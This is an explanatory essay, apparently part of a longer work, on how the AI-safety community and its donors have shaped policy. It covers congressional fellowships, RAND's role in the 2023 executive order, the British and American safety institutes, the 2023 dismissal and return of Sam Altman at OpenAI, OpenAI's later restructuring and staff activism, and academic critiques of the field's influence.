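Two months later Bordelon (2023), in *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants*, described a similar, industry-funded programme. Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who advised OpenAI and Microsoft's chief executive, had dinner with the head of AAAS in July 2023 and suggested sending AI specialists to Congress quickly. He then wrote to friends who ran technology companies to ask for money. By October six fellows were working for Heinrich, Rounds, three other senators and the Senate Banking Committee.

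Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia supplied about 35% of the fellowship's funding. Foundations, nonprofits and individuals supplied the rest, including $150,000 from Horizon, the nonprofit funded by AI-safety donors. Two of Schumer's three AI lieutenants had fellows from both Horizon and this fellowship.

AAAS said the companies could not choose the fellows or their offices, which was also Open Philanthropy's defence. Stretton applied the same standard as before, asking how people would feel if large banks paid for staff on the Banking Committee. The companies have a clearer conflict of interest, because Congress's decisions about AI directly affect their revenue. But Horizon had more AI fellows, and one couple had paid for its entire first cohort. If it is improper for outsiders to pay the salaries of people working in a senator's office, both programmes are improper. Disclosing the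 original donors would improve both.

TechCongress, another fellowship, started with money from LinkedIn's co-founder but later stopped taking corporate funds. Its founder, Travis Moore, was once a congressional aide and had to ask a big technology company to explain a cybersecurity bill to him. He argues that aides who understand technology can better resist lobbyists, but he regards it as a warning sign when an applicant wants to work only on AI. He says two-thirds of his fellows would like to stay in Congress but fewer than a third can, because offices lack the money to hire them.

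Companies have other ways of reaching the same staff. In June 2026 an industry nonprofit flew a dozen congressional aides to Austin to meet executives and lobbyists from Google, Nvidia, Dell and other firms (Shaw 2026, *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants*). In 2025 Meta spent $26 million on lobbying across all subjects, and Google spent $16.5 million. By comparison, Horizon's recorded income averaged about $10 million a year.

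### RAND and the 2023 executive order

Unlike fellows, who usually work under someone else's direction, a think tank can draft a policy and offer it to the White House. RAND, a research organisation, has advised the US government since the 1940s. Jason Matheny, the founder of CSET and a former official in the Biden White House, became its head in 2022. In April and May 2023 Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million for work on AI risk and $10 million for biosecurity, and let Matheny decide how to spend both. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research (2024)* records another $2.5 million on similar terms, for policy training and research.

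That April, Jeff Alstott, a senior RAND scientist who had worked in the Biden White House, circulated a detailed plan for licensing advanced AI. He wrote that he had shared it with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties. He said it was "not a RAND report" and asked recipients to keep it and his name off the public internet. RAND later explained that the plan was not yet final.

President Biden signed his executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. Days earlier, Matheny had told RAND staff that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls and a key executive action", according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Politico reported that Alstott and others at RAND had given the White House substantial written drafts, especially for Section 4, which dealt with safety. Senator Ted Cruz repeated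 this report in a letter to Matheny published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024). He added that the order contained all six recommendations that a RAND official had made to Congress in September 2023. Cruz was a hostile source, and he wrongly called Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of the AI companies, but RAND accepted that it had made initial recommendations for some provisions.

That admission matters because whoever writes the first draft usually has more influence than whoever corrects it. An AI researcher quoted by Politico, and later by Liberty Nation, said that RAND had gone from a "technical assistance operation" to an "influence operation" by proposing key provisions instead of helping officials with their own. Bordelon reported in *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy* (2023) that some RAND employees worried the think tank had become a vehicle for effective altruists'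 ideas.

RAND said that strict guidelines kept funders from influencing its conclusions. That may well be true, but Matheny already thought AI could be catastrophic, so Open Philanthropy only had to give him more money to act on his views, not change his mind.

### Was the reporting threshold regulatory capture?

Critics often describe this sort of influence as regulatory capture, meaning that a private interest shapes the rules to serve itself. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, a 2024 study, Wei, Ezell and colleagues define capture more narrowly than most of those critics do: the policy outcome must harm the public interest, and industry influence must have brought it about. Under this definition, it is not capture when a company persuades officials to adopt a good rule, or when officials devise a bad rule by themselves.

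In 17 interviews, experts discussed how AI companies influence US policy. Agenda-setting, or influencing what problems and remedies officials consider, came up in 15. For example, companies may present regulation mainly as a danger in the race with China. Advocacy, including lobbying, private meetings and dinners, came up in 13. Information management, such as withholding facts about training data while publicising flattering examples, came up in nine. Most interviewees did not think industry had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI. They worried more about weak rules, or none, than about heavy rules that would protect big companies from competition.

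Wei was a fellow at RAND, and gifts from RAND's supporters paid for the study, which covers only corporate influence. By its definition, a foundation or think tank without an industry behind it cannot capture anything. The study's distinctions are still useful if applied to donors as well as companies.

The executive order required any company training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, more than any publicly known model had used at the time, to notify the government. The company also had to report how it protected the model's weights and the results of its safety tests. RAND recommended reporting requirements and helped to draft them, White House officials settled the text, and Biden signed the order. No public record identifies who chose the 10²⁶ threshold.

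RAND's drafts and Alstott's meetings with congressional staff were advocacy. Developing and promoting the idea that regulators should concentrate on the few largest models was agenda-setting, and Open Philanthropy had paid many of the people who did it. Alstott had also engaged in a little information management by trying to keep his related licensing plan out of public view. The order itself, however, made companies disclose things that only they knew.

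Regulatory capture is much harder to find. The rule burdened established AI companies and left small developers alone, although Cruz argued that the order would protect the established companies. Having to report to the Commerce Department does not keep a competitor out of the market. The rule gave the government information and gave safety advocates a precedent they hoped to build on. Someone who thinks the threat is imaginary could still call it a waste of money, but it would be strange for the AI industry to have paid for a rule that mainly inconveniences OpenAI and Google. Alstott's licensing plan would have been a more plausible case of capture, because a licence can keep competitors out, but Congress never enacted it.

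Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, so the rule lasted less than 15 months. RAND had considerable influence over the text, but that influence depended on a president keeping the order in force.

### The British and American safety institutes

Britain used public money to put experts inside government. In April 2023 it announced £100 million for a taskforce on the most capable models, and Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became its chair. That November the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, had worked at the Future of Humanity Institute and OpenAI, and Geoffrey Irving, its research director, had worked on safety at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The government exempted the institute from the usual civil-service pay limits so it could compete for such people. In October 2023 Bordelon wrote that researchers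 with ties to effective altruism largely dominated Britain's work on regulating advanced AI.

That looks like a greater success for the safety community than anything Horizon achieved in Washington, and easier to defend, because ministers created the institute, Parliament can question them about it, and taxpayers pay the staff. But the institute depended on the labs' cooperation. In June 2023 Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had promised Britain early or priority access to their models, but no law required them to provide it. By late 2024 the institute and its American counterpart were jointly testing some OpenAI and Anthropic models before release.

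The American institute, part of the Commerce Department, also hired from the AI-safety community. Paul Christiano left Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2024 to become the institute's head of AI safety. By then he had held roles on almost every side of the relationship between donors, labs and regulators. That August, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the institute test their models before and after release.

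Both institutes survived the change of administration in Washington, but both dropped "safety" from their names. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and in June the US Commerce Department renamed its own the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

### Policy and staffing after 2025

Trump revoked the executive order after returning to office, but his return did not remove the fellows in Congress, because a president cannot dismiss a senator's staff. Horizon had also prepared for a Republican government. The Washington Examiner counted nine Horizon placements in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, and found that the conservative Heritage Foundation had also taken Horizon fellows. In 2026 Horizon was recruiting experienced people for quick placement in the executive branch. RAND received another $2.5 million from Open Philanthropy in 2025.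 Most of Biden's leading AI officials went to universities and think tanks, and a few to AI companies, according to Pirate Wires' *Biden's AI Policy Team*.

The clearest sign that placing people in government can change policy is the case of Ben Buchanan, a more senior official. While Matheny was in the White House, he used the Intergovernmental Personnel Act to bring in Buchanan from CSET, which Open Philanthropy funded almost entirely. Buchanan became one of the main designers of the limits on selling advanced chips to China. Georgetown University kept paying his salary, but the government reimbursed it, so no donor paid for his time in office. Buchanan says he answered only to the president and senior White House staff. National-security officials had their own reasons to want chip controls, so the policy might have come without him, though perhaps in a different form. The Trump administration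 later rescinded one of the Biden chip rules.

There is little evidence of how much the fellows themselves influenced policy. Horizon has said that one fellow did work "supporting export controls" at the House Foreign Affairs Committee. Senator Jim Banks, who had hosted another, introduced a bill in 2025 to give American buyers priority for advanced chips, but his office did not say whether the fellow had helped. Some fellows have published essays against heavy regulation and against predictions of an AI apocalypse, which counts against the view that Horizon's fellows share a common plan.

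Congress had still not regulated AI in any meaningful way by early 2026, according to Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* (2026). Four years of fellowships had not produced the licensing law that several people in Open Philanthropy's network wanted. In Congress, the fellowships mainly supplied staff. The network's policy successes came from a few experienced people with access to the White House, and another president could undo those successes without asking Congress. Fellows may have a larger effect as they become senior, but that effect will be harder to trace to a donor.

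Congress could reduce its dependence on these donors by hiring its own experts. Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-of-centre think tank that runs its own AI fellowship for conservatives, estimates that a modern Office of Technology Assessment would cost close to $100 million. Few politicians ask for the money, because voters tend to believe Congress already has too many staff.

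## November 2023: OpenAI's board dismisses Sam Altman and reverses itself

On 17 November 2023, less than three weeks after President Biden signed his executive order on AI, four directors of OpenAI dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Two of the four had close ties to effective altruism, and no one that close to the AI safety community had used so much formal power over a frontier lab before. Within five days Altman was back and three of the four had lost their seats. The directors had the legal right to dismiss him, but OpenAI's employees, its executives and Microsoft would not accept the decision.

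### A nonprofit in control of a company

The nonprofit's board controlled the for-profit business that OpenAI had created in 2019. Investors could earn only a limited multiple of their money, and any profit above that cap would go to the nonprofit. The Fletcher School puts Microsoft's cap at 100 times its first investment of $1 billion, and says Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion in total by 2024. Microsoft got no board seat or vote for this money.

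The directors owed their duty to OpenAI's mission of making sure that artificial general intelligence benefits everyone. Fortune (2023) quoted OpenAI's charter that week: "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." Humanity cannot question a director or vote one out, so much depended on who the directors were. *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI* likewise says that the legal structure protected the charitable purpose only as well as the directors carried out their duties.

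By November 2023 the board had six members. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman, Greg Brockman (its president) and Ilya Sutskever (its chief scientist). The other three were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner of CSET, who had come from Open Philanthropy. McCauley had been a trustee of Effective Ventures, the charity that housed several of effective altruism's main organisations. D'Angelo had a business tie to Dustin Moskovitz, the movement's largest donor, as a board member of Moskovitz's software company, Asana. Sutskever worried about superintelligence but did not come from effective altruism.

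Three other directors had left earlier that year, and the board had not replaced them. If it had still had nine members, four votes would not have been a majority. Sutskever later said under oath that he had thought about removing Altman for at least a year, but that it had not seemed feasible until most of the board was no longer "obviously friendly with Sam".

### The five days

The four directors signed the dismissal on Thursday 16 November, according to *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026). On Friday they announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no example. They made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. They also removed Brockman from the board, and he resigned that day. At a hurried staff meeting, at least two employees asked Sutskever whether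 the dismissal was a "coup" or a "hostile takeover", Victor, Palazzolo and colleagues reported.

Over the weekend the directors negotiated over Altman's return and briefly discussed a merger with Anthropic. On Sunday night they gave up on both and appointed Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch, to replace Murati. They told staff in a statement that Altman's lack of transparency had undermined their ability to supervise the company, but again gave no example.

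On Monday Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said Altman and Brockman would lead a new research team at Microsoft, and offered a job to everyone at OpenAI. More than 750 of about 770 employees signed a letter, with Murati's name first, threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal three days earlier, also signed and said he deeply regretted his part in it.

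Many of the people who signed were also about to become rich. Investors led by Thrive Capital had been preparing to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. OpenAI would not have fetched that price without Altman or most of its researchers, so the sale was unlikely to go ahead unless the board gave way.

Late on Tuesday, Altman returned as chief executive under a new board of three: Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce; Lawrence Summers, a former US treasury secretary; and D'Angelo, the only director to stay. As concessions to the departing directors, Altman and Brockman stayed off the new board and Altman accepted an outside investigation. Altman regained his board seat in March 2024.

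### Was it an "EA coup"?

Many people in Silicon Valley concluded that effective altruists had removed a successful chief executive in order to slow AI down. There is some evidence for this. Toner and McCauley supplied half the votes, and the motion needed both. Toner also had a personal reason to move against Altman, who had tried to get her off the board over a paper she published in October 2023 that compared OpenAI unfavourably with Anthropic. Sutskever testified that when executives warned that OpenAI would be destroyed, Toner answered that this would be consistent with its mission. Employees had also been arguing about whether the company was developing AI safely enough.

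The talks with Anthropic look worst for the board. Sutskever remembered a call with Dario and Daniela Amodei about a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership, and said that Toner was the director who most favoured it. In a post quoted by the Marketing AI Institute, Toner denied that she had arranged the call or that the other directors had supported a merger. At the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit, she called a merger only "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options" (Field and Lopatto, 2026, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*). All accounts place the talks after the dismissal, and they ended almost immediately. The directors had also begun by promoting Murati, which they would hardly have done if they had meant to give OpenAI to Anthropic.

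The complaints that led to the dismissal came mostly from executives with no connection to effective altruism. Sutskever told the directors of his concerns and, at their request, wrote a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He said he had spent a year collecting evidence (Reuters, *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof*, 2026). Much of it was screenshots from Murati, who testified that Altman would tell one person one thing and another "completely the opposite" (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). She called her concerns "completely management related".

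Toner's account is similar. According to Fortune (2026), she testified that there was "no one single cause" but a pattern involving Altman's honesty, candour and resistance to oversight. McCauley gave much the same reasons and added that the board had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported. Shear denied at the time that any specific disagreement about safety had caused the dismissal. He said he was not "crazy enough" to take the job without the board's support for selling OpenAI's models, Fortune (2023) reported.

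The law firm WilmerHale investigated for the new board and also found that the directors had dismissed Altman because of a breakdown of trust, not because of concern about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances, according to the summary that OpenAI published in March 2024. WilmerHale concluded that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. Taylor and Summers, who owed their seats to the deal that brought Altman back, made up the committee in charge of the review. OpenAI never released the full report. Shivon Zilis, a former director who is close to Musk, testified that this secrecy worried her more than anything else, according to a live blog by Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026).

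Candour and safety are hard to separate completely, because several of Altman's alleged untruths were about safety reviews. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* reports that he told the board a joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three changes to GPT-4, when it had approved one. It also reports that he did not tell the directors that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval. According to Futurism, Murati testified that Altman once told her, wrongly, that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a model to skip the internal safety board. Other complaints had little to do with safety, such as his failure to mention that he personally owned OpenAI's start-up fund.

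David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side paid to testify, said that a board cannot accept a false report about how OpenAI had checked GPT-4, even if the model turns out to be harmless. That seems right, because the directors were supposed to judge whether OpenAI was being careful, and they could not do so with unreliable information. Toner said that she learned of ChatGPT's release from screenshots on Twitter and was not surprised, because she was "used to the board not being very informed about things".

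Most of the witnesses had something to gain. Musk's lawyers wanted to discredit Altman, and Murati and Sutskever now run competing companies. But Sutskever also stood to lose money if his testimony hurt OpenAI, since he valued his shares in the company at about $7 billion in 2026, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026). The accusations were also less independent than they look, which is a better reason for caution. Sutskever admitted that he had believed Murati's claims without checking them, including one about a skipped safety review, and the directors then relied partly on his memo. Altman spoke of "misunderstandings" and testified, "I was not trying to deceive the board."

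"EA coup" is therefore a poor description of the motive, though it better describes how the board reached a majority. Effective altruism had helped to shape two of the directors, and directors without that background might have been more forgiving of a chief executive who was making everyone money. But no donor or organisation is known to have planned the dismissal, and the directors' lack of preparation is evidence that nobody had.

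### Why the directors could not make it stick

Microsoft had no vote on OpenAI's board, but it had more influence over the outcome than the directors did. Employees who threaten to resign together usually risk their income, and Nadella's offer removed most of that risk. Fortune (2023) judged that the threat of a brain drain ended the affair. Nadella testified that he had wanted to "hang onto the band that created all this technology, one way or the other". OpenAI also ran on Microsoft's computers. During the crisis, Nadella told an interviewer that Microsoft was "below them, above them, around them". He later explained that he meant computing power below, products such as Microsoft's Copilot above, and access to the models around.

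The shares gave employees a strong reason to want Altman back, though money doesn't fully explain the letter. An employee with no shares might also object to losing a popular boss without being told why. Toner first gave the public a detailed account in May 2024 (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*), when it could no longer change the outcome. Altman and Brockman had given their account sooner. According to McCauley, the directors heard that the two men were phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup".

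The directors also had not prepared any allies. They did not consult Microsoft or any other investor, or give Altman or Brockman a chance to reply. Sutskever said he had expected the staff not to feel strongly either way. The loss of Murati's support was the most damaging, because she had supplied much of the evidence and then campaigned for Altman's return. Toner said that Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". Murati answered that the directors "had not followed a process that could be trusted".

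Sutskever sent his memo only to the three outside directors, as a disappearing email, because he thought that if Altman learned of the discussions he would "find a way to make them disappear". Secrecy may well have been necessary to win the vote, but it left the directors with no one to defend the decision afterwards. They could at least have drafted a statement with a few examples and found a chief executive who agreed with them. Sutskever later called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience.

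The directors could also have refused to resign. Murati texted Altman during the negotiations that they "don't care if everyone quits". But nearly all the staff would have gone to Microsoft, a company with no charitable mission, and continued the same work there, leaving the nonprofit in control of a company with almost no employees. Toner's remark about the mission makes sense if OpenAI's collapse would have slowed dangerous research, but it is hard to see how moving the research to Microsoft would have done so. Given the position they had put themselves in, the directors were probably right to give way.

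### What became of the nonprofit's control

The nonprofit kept its legal powers after Altman returned, but a different board held them. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that the new directors did not seem to have "the same kind of safety experience". During 2024 the company dissolved both her team, which studied how to prepare for AGI, and the Superalignment team, which worked on keeping very capable AI under human control.

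Jan Leike, who had led Superalignment with Sutskever, resigned in May 2024, writing that safety had taken second place to products, and joined Anthropic. John Schulman, a co-founder who had helped to launch ChatGPT, left for Anthropic in August, Fortune (2024) reported. Sutskever left too, but he testified that he had a "big new vision" that suited a new company better, so his departure is weaker evidence of a quarrel over safety. OpenAI had required departing employees to agree not to criticise it or risk losing shares they had already earned. It dropped this term in May 2024 after reporters revealed it. People who left one at a time had little bargaining power, and each departure removed someone who might have argued for caution inside the company.

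By September 2024 Altman was planning to end the nonprofit's control altogether, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. Investors who put in $6.6 billion late that year could convert their investment into debt unless OpenAI became a more conventional company. Opponents, including former employees, appealed to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who police charities. In Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, they argued that control over how AGI is developed was one of the charity's assets, and that giving it up would endanger the charity's purpose.

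OpenAI abandoned that part of the plan in May 2025 after talks with both attorneys general. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the restructuring that took effect on 28 October 2025 replaced the capped-profit company with OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation, and renamed the nonprofit the OpenAI Foundation. The restructuring also removed the cap on profits. The Foundation received about 26% of the shares and Microsoft about 27%, while employees and other investors held the rest.

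A follow-up from Not For Private Gain raised the campaigners' remaining objection, that directors of a public benefit corporation need not put the mission above investors' interests. The attorneys general's conditions only partly addressed this. The company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits, when they decide questions of safety and security, but they may weigh the mission against profit on everything else. The Foundation also keeps the safety committee, which can halt a release, and the attorneys general receive notice of significant changes.

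The Foundation has more formal power than Anthropic's trust because it can appoint and remove every director of the company, not just a majority. But when the new structure took effect, all but one of the Foundation's own directors also sat on the company's board, so they were largely supervising themselves. In May 2026 a judge accepted an advisory jury's verdict and dismissed Musk's claims, as KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* reports, and the structure survived. The Foundation could still legally bring about Altman's dismissal, but it would face the same employees and the same dependence on outside computing power as the board did in 2023, and the company is now worth ten times as much.

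### Staff against executives in 2026

In 2023 OpenAI's employees used their power to bring back Sam Altman as chief executive. By 2026 some of them were using it to oppose the company's leaders and support regulation. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, attributes this power to the scarcity of their skills. Labs cannot build better models without a few highly specialised researchers, and in 2025 competition for the best of them pushed pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars. These researchers can criticise their employer in public at little risk because every rival wants to hire them.

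The main quarrel at OpenAI was over Leading the Future, a super PAC that opposes many state AI rules. Brockman and his wife had given it $25 million. At a tense meeting in May 2026, employees pressed Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs, to clarify OpenAI's links to the group, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. On 1 June the company published a post distancing itself from the group, after Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, had previewed it to staff (Lovely, 2026, *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down*). At the end of September Brockman told staff he had no plans to give a second $25 million, calling the matter "so much of a distraction" (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*).

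Seven OpenAI employees had also given more than $215,000 to a rival super PAC (Fearn 2026, *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President*). That was less than 1% of the donation Brockman gave up, so pressure at work kept far more money out of the election than the employees could have matched.

The employees' effect on OpenAI's policy is less certain than their effect on the donation, which Brockman had planned and then dropped while his staff were objecting. Employees told Curi that they had helped to move the company from resisting regulation towards supporting a transparency bill in Illinois and an independent auditing bill in California. An OpenAI spokesperson credited the technology's rapid progress instead, and people close to the labs said that executives were also responding to safety incidents and a political backlash. All of these probably contributed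 to the change in policy.

Anthropic's leaders faced similar pressure from their researchers. The researchers complicated the company's attempts to reach a deal with the Pentagon, Curi writes, and when Jacob Coxon resigned and publicly attacked its safety practices, several employees endorsed his concerns. A source close to the Trump administration complained that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI in policy debates. Nobody outside the labs chose these researchers or can remove them, so they have no more of a public mandate than the executives they oppose.

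On 1 October 2026 OpenAI fired three employees. *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (Huo, 2026) reports that the three said they were punished for speaking out about safety, while the company said they had mishandled sensitive information. They had helped investigate a hack of the AI platform Hugging Face, which makes both accounts plausible, since such work involves both safety failures and confidential material. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that they published a letter and that OpenAI replied with an internal memo and a public statement. OpenAI can replace three people, even very good ones. To make OpenAI reverse a decision, as in 2023, researchers would need hundreds of colleagues willing to leave with them and another company ready to hire them all.

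## 2021 to 2024: Critics inside and outside describe the community's power

Two years before OpenAI's directors tried to act on their duty to humanity, the researchers Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp objected that very few people were deciding what humanity needed. Both worked in the field they were criticising, Cremer at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and Kemp at the Cambridge centre that Tallinn had helped to found. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) agreed that human extinction deserved serious study, but objected to the field's dominant framework, which they named the "techno-utopian approach".

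### Who defines a catastrophe?

The techno-utopian approach combines a strong form of longtermism with transhumanism and total utilitarianism. Transhumanists see value in people making themselves more than human. Total utilitarians want as much well-being as possible, which gives them a reason to want enormous numbers of happy people in the future.

These beliefs affect what counts as a disaster. Bostrom defined existential risk to include a permanent failure to reach "technological maturity", roughly the greatest possible economic productivity and control over nature. Under his definition, it would be an existential catastrophe if humanity lived fairly and sustainably for another billion years without major new technology, just as it would be if a nuclear war killed everyone. Cremer and Kemp doubted that many people would agree. They cited a survey of philosophers in which only 23.6% were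 consequentialists, who judge actions by their results. Total utilitarians are a small part of that group.

The definition also limits the remedies, because someone who counts stagnation as a catastrophe can hardly recommend giving up a powerful technology. In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord rated AI as the largest existential risk of the next hundred years, yet he recommended research on safe AGI rather than delaying or stopping AGI development. Cremer and Kemp noted that the field was often willing to ban dangerous experiments in biology. One explanation they offered was that a techno-utopian future needs AGI but not deadlier viruses.

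Critics also feared how governments might use the idea of existential risk. Bostrom had argued that some future inventions might make worldwide surveillance necessary, and had imagined everyone wearing a "freedom tag" fitted with cameras and microphones. He published this in a policy journal with a list of policy implications, though his defenders can call it a thought experiment.

The field's money came from a few very rich people. By Cremer and Kemp's count, Open Philanthropy had granted $196 million for work on risks from AI by December 2021. Some donors also held advisory positions. Cremer and Kemp called the field elitist, using the political theorist Hélène Landemore's definition of an elite as a group that holds decision-making power and that a random draw from the population would be unlikely to produce. As evidence that the field's scholars influence decisions, they pointed out that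 a report by the UN Secretary-General had used the term "existential risk" and that Boris Johnson, then Britain's prime minister, had cited Ord.

Landemore's definition would also count most central bankers and epidemiologists as elites, and a mention in a speech doesn't show that someone shaped a decision. The argument about values is also stronger against longtermism than against AI safety. Someone who expects AI to kill people now alive doesn't need a theory about future generations to object, and Cremer and Kemp accepted that nearly everybody wants to avoid extinction. People disagree much more about which risks are worth taking to avoid it, and a few donors and philosophers have no special claim to decide that for everyone else.

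Cremer and Kemp wanted the field to recruit from more disciplines and backgrounds, and to put its policy recommendations to citizens' assemblies. They argued that diverse groups reason better and that voters restrain extreme plans. Much of their evidence came from dangers that people can see, such as famine and war, so it may not apply to a machine that nobody has built. They also noted complaints that citizens are too cautious about nuclear power and genetically modified crops. If citizens were equally cautious about AI, a more democratic field would have been less friendly to the labs.

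About 20 people reviewed the paper, which went through 28 versions. Cremer wrote afterwards that some senior scholars had tried to prevent its publication because they feared offending donors such as Open Philanthropy. She did not know whether the fear was warranted, and said that many effective altruists had read the paper fairly and improved it. William MacAskill replied that he was excited to fund in-depth criticism, but critics who took the money would also have depended on the movement's donors. When Cremer and Kemp republished the paper in 2024, they added a summary in which they described the dominant approach as serving the interests of elites who contribute to existential risk.

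### A community that produces its own experts

Shazeda Ahmed, who studies technology and politics, began examining the field with four Princeton colleagues in 2022. They started with the FTX Future Fund, Bankman-Fried's grantmaker, to find out who did AI-safety work. In 2024 they published *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, which describes AI safety as an "epistemic community", a group that shares values and methods of producing knowledge. They qualitatively analysed four places where the community forms and spreads its ideas, so their study can explain how its influence works but cannot measure how much it has. Princeton CITP, the university's centre for technology policy, presented the study alongside the group's companion project on how alignment specialists do their work.

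The four places were online forums and career advice, forecasting, research, and prize competitions. Forums and career advisers bring people in and teach them a common vocabulary. These recruits use forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive to judge how urgent the work is. Researchers post many of their results on the forums without peer review, so that others can build on them within days. Prizes draw newcomers to questions the sponsors choose. According to Ahmed's team, these activities reinforce one another. An alarming forecast can make changing careers look sensible, and some of those who change careers then produce research and forecasts of their own.

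In *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an episode of the podcast Overthink, Ahmed said the community had also created its own philanthropies, think tanks and polling organisations, whose statistics reached journalists and officials. People often asked her whether this distorted how such institutions should work. She thought it did not, because the community was using them as they were designed to be used. Her answer limits the accusation a good deal, since business lobbies and environmental groups also commission polls and fund think tanks. She also found most of the people she interviewed "very earnest".

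Ahmed's best point was that AI safety was no longer neglected. 80,000 Hours had recommended the field partly because so few people worked on it, but by the time she spoke it had plenty of money. "What is this community actually going to do with its power?" she asked. She also thought that universities and companies had fallen for hype about AI. That judgement looks worse now, because AI has become far more capable since, but her question about power matters even more if the community was right about the technology.

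Kevin Frazier, the law professor who later called Anthropic's trust a gamble, read the study and came to a milder conclusion. *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain* (Frazier, 2024) describes members from many countries and professions, some of whom would lose money if governments regulated AI. He thought this variety made the community hard to dismiss as insular. He also judged that its early efforts had failed, since the 2023 letter asking for a pause had drawn press coverage but had not slowed AI development. Frazier had his own connections to the field, as a director of a centre on law and AI risk and a fellow of Tarbell, the journalism charity that receives money from Coefficient Giving.

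People from many countries can still think alike if they have all read the same few books, which Ahmed listed as *Superintelligence*, *The Precipice* and MacAskill's works on effective altruism. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, trace most of the field's early influential writing to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute, where only a minority had a background in technical AI research. They say uniformity would be unusually dangerous in this field because some of the harms its members worry about may appear only in the future, so a mistaken strategy can go uncorrected for years.

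Later research suggests that the field is still rather closed. A network analysis of more than 6,000 papers found only fragile connections between AI safety and AI ethics, which studies harms such as bias and surveillance. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that by building their own intellectual world, safety researchers escaped some of academia's faults but may also have lost some of its strengths. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes a code of conduct to counter the community's heavy reliance on trust and reputation. The code would require researchers to document their work, publish their materials and disclose the results of attempts to break their systems. These rules would make it easier for outsiders to check claims, but would not give them a say in which research donors fund.

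### The TESCREAL argument

In April 2024 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, one of the best-known critics of the AI industry, and the philosopher Émile Torres, a former longtermist, made a much harsher accusation in their paper on the "TESCREAL bundle". The letters stand for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Extropians, singularitarians and cosmists all hope, in different ways, that technology will take humanity far beyond its present limits. Rationalists are the people who gathered around Yudkowsky's writing on how to think clearly.

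Gebru and Torres asked why companies were racing to build AGI when nobody had shown that society needed it. They answered that many of the field's founders and funders shared a utopian ideology, which they traced to the eugenics movement of the early twentieth century. Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism", was a prominent eugenicist. Gebru and Torres argued that the eugenicists' wish to breed better humans survives in the wish to create superior beings with technology, and that this pursuit harms vulnerable people through exploited labour and biased systems. They also argued on engineering grounds that companies should build systems for specific purposes, because nobody can properly test a machine that is supposed to do everything.

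The historical links are real, but they don't show that the movements share a plan. Francis Galton and Karl Pearson, who founded much of modern statistics, were also eugenicists, and few people consider that a reason to distrust the correlation coefficient. The bundle also includes both transhumanists who want AGI as fast as possible and Yudkowsky, who wants governments to stop anyone from building it. Belonging to the bundle is therefore a poor guide to which laws someone supports.

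Cremer and Kemp had answered a similar objection to their term "techno-utopian approach" by comparing it to "capitalism", which is a useful term even though capitalist countries differ. That defence justifies using one name for a group of related ideas, but showing that people shared a plan requires other evidence, such as funding or introductions. Some exists, including Yudkowsky's introduction of DeepMind's founders to Thiel, but it does not depend on anything Huxley wrote.

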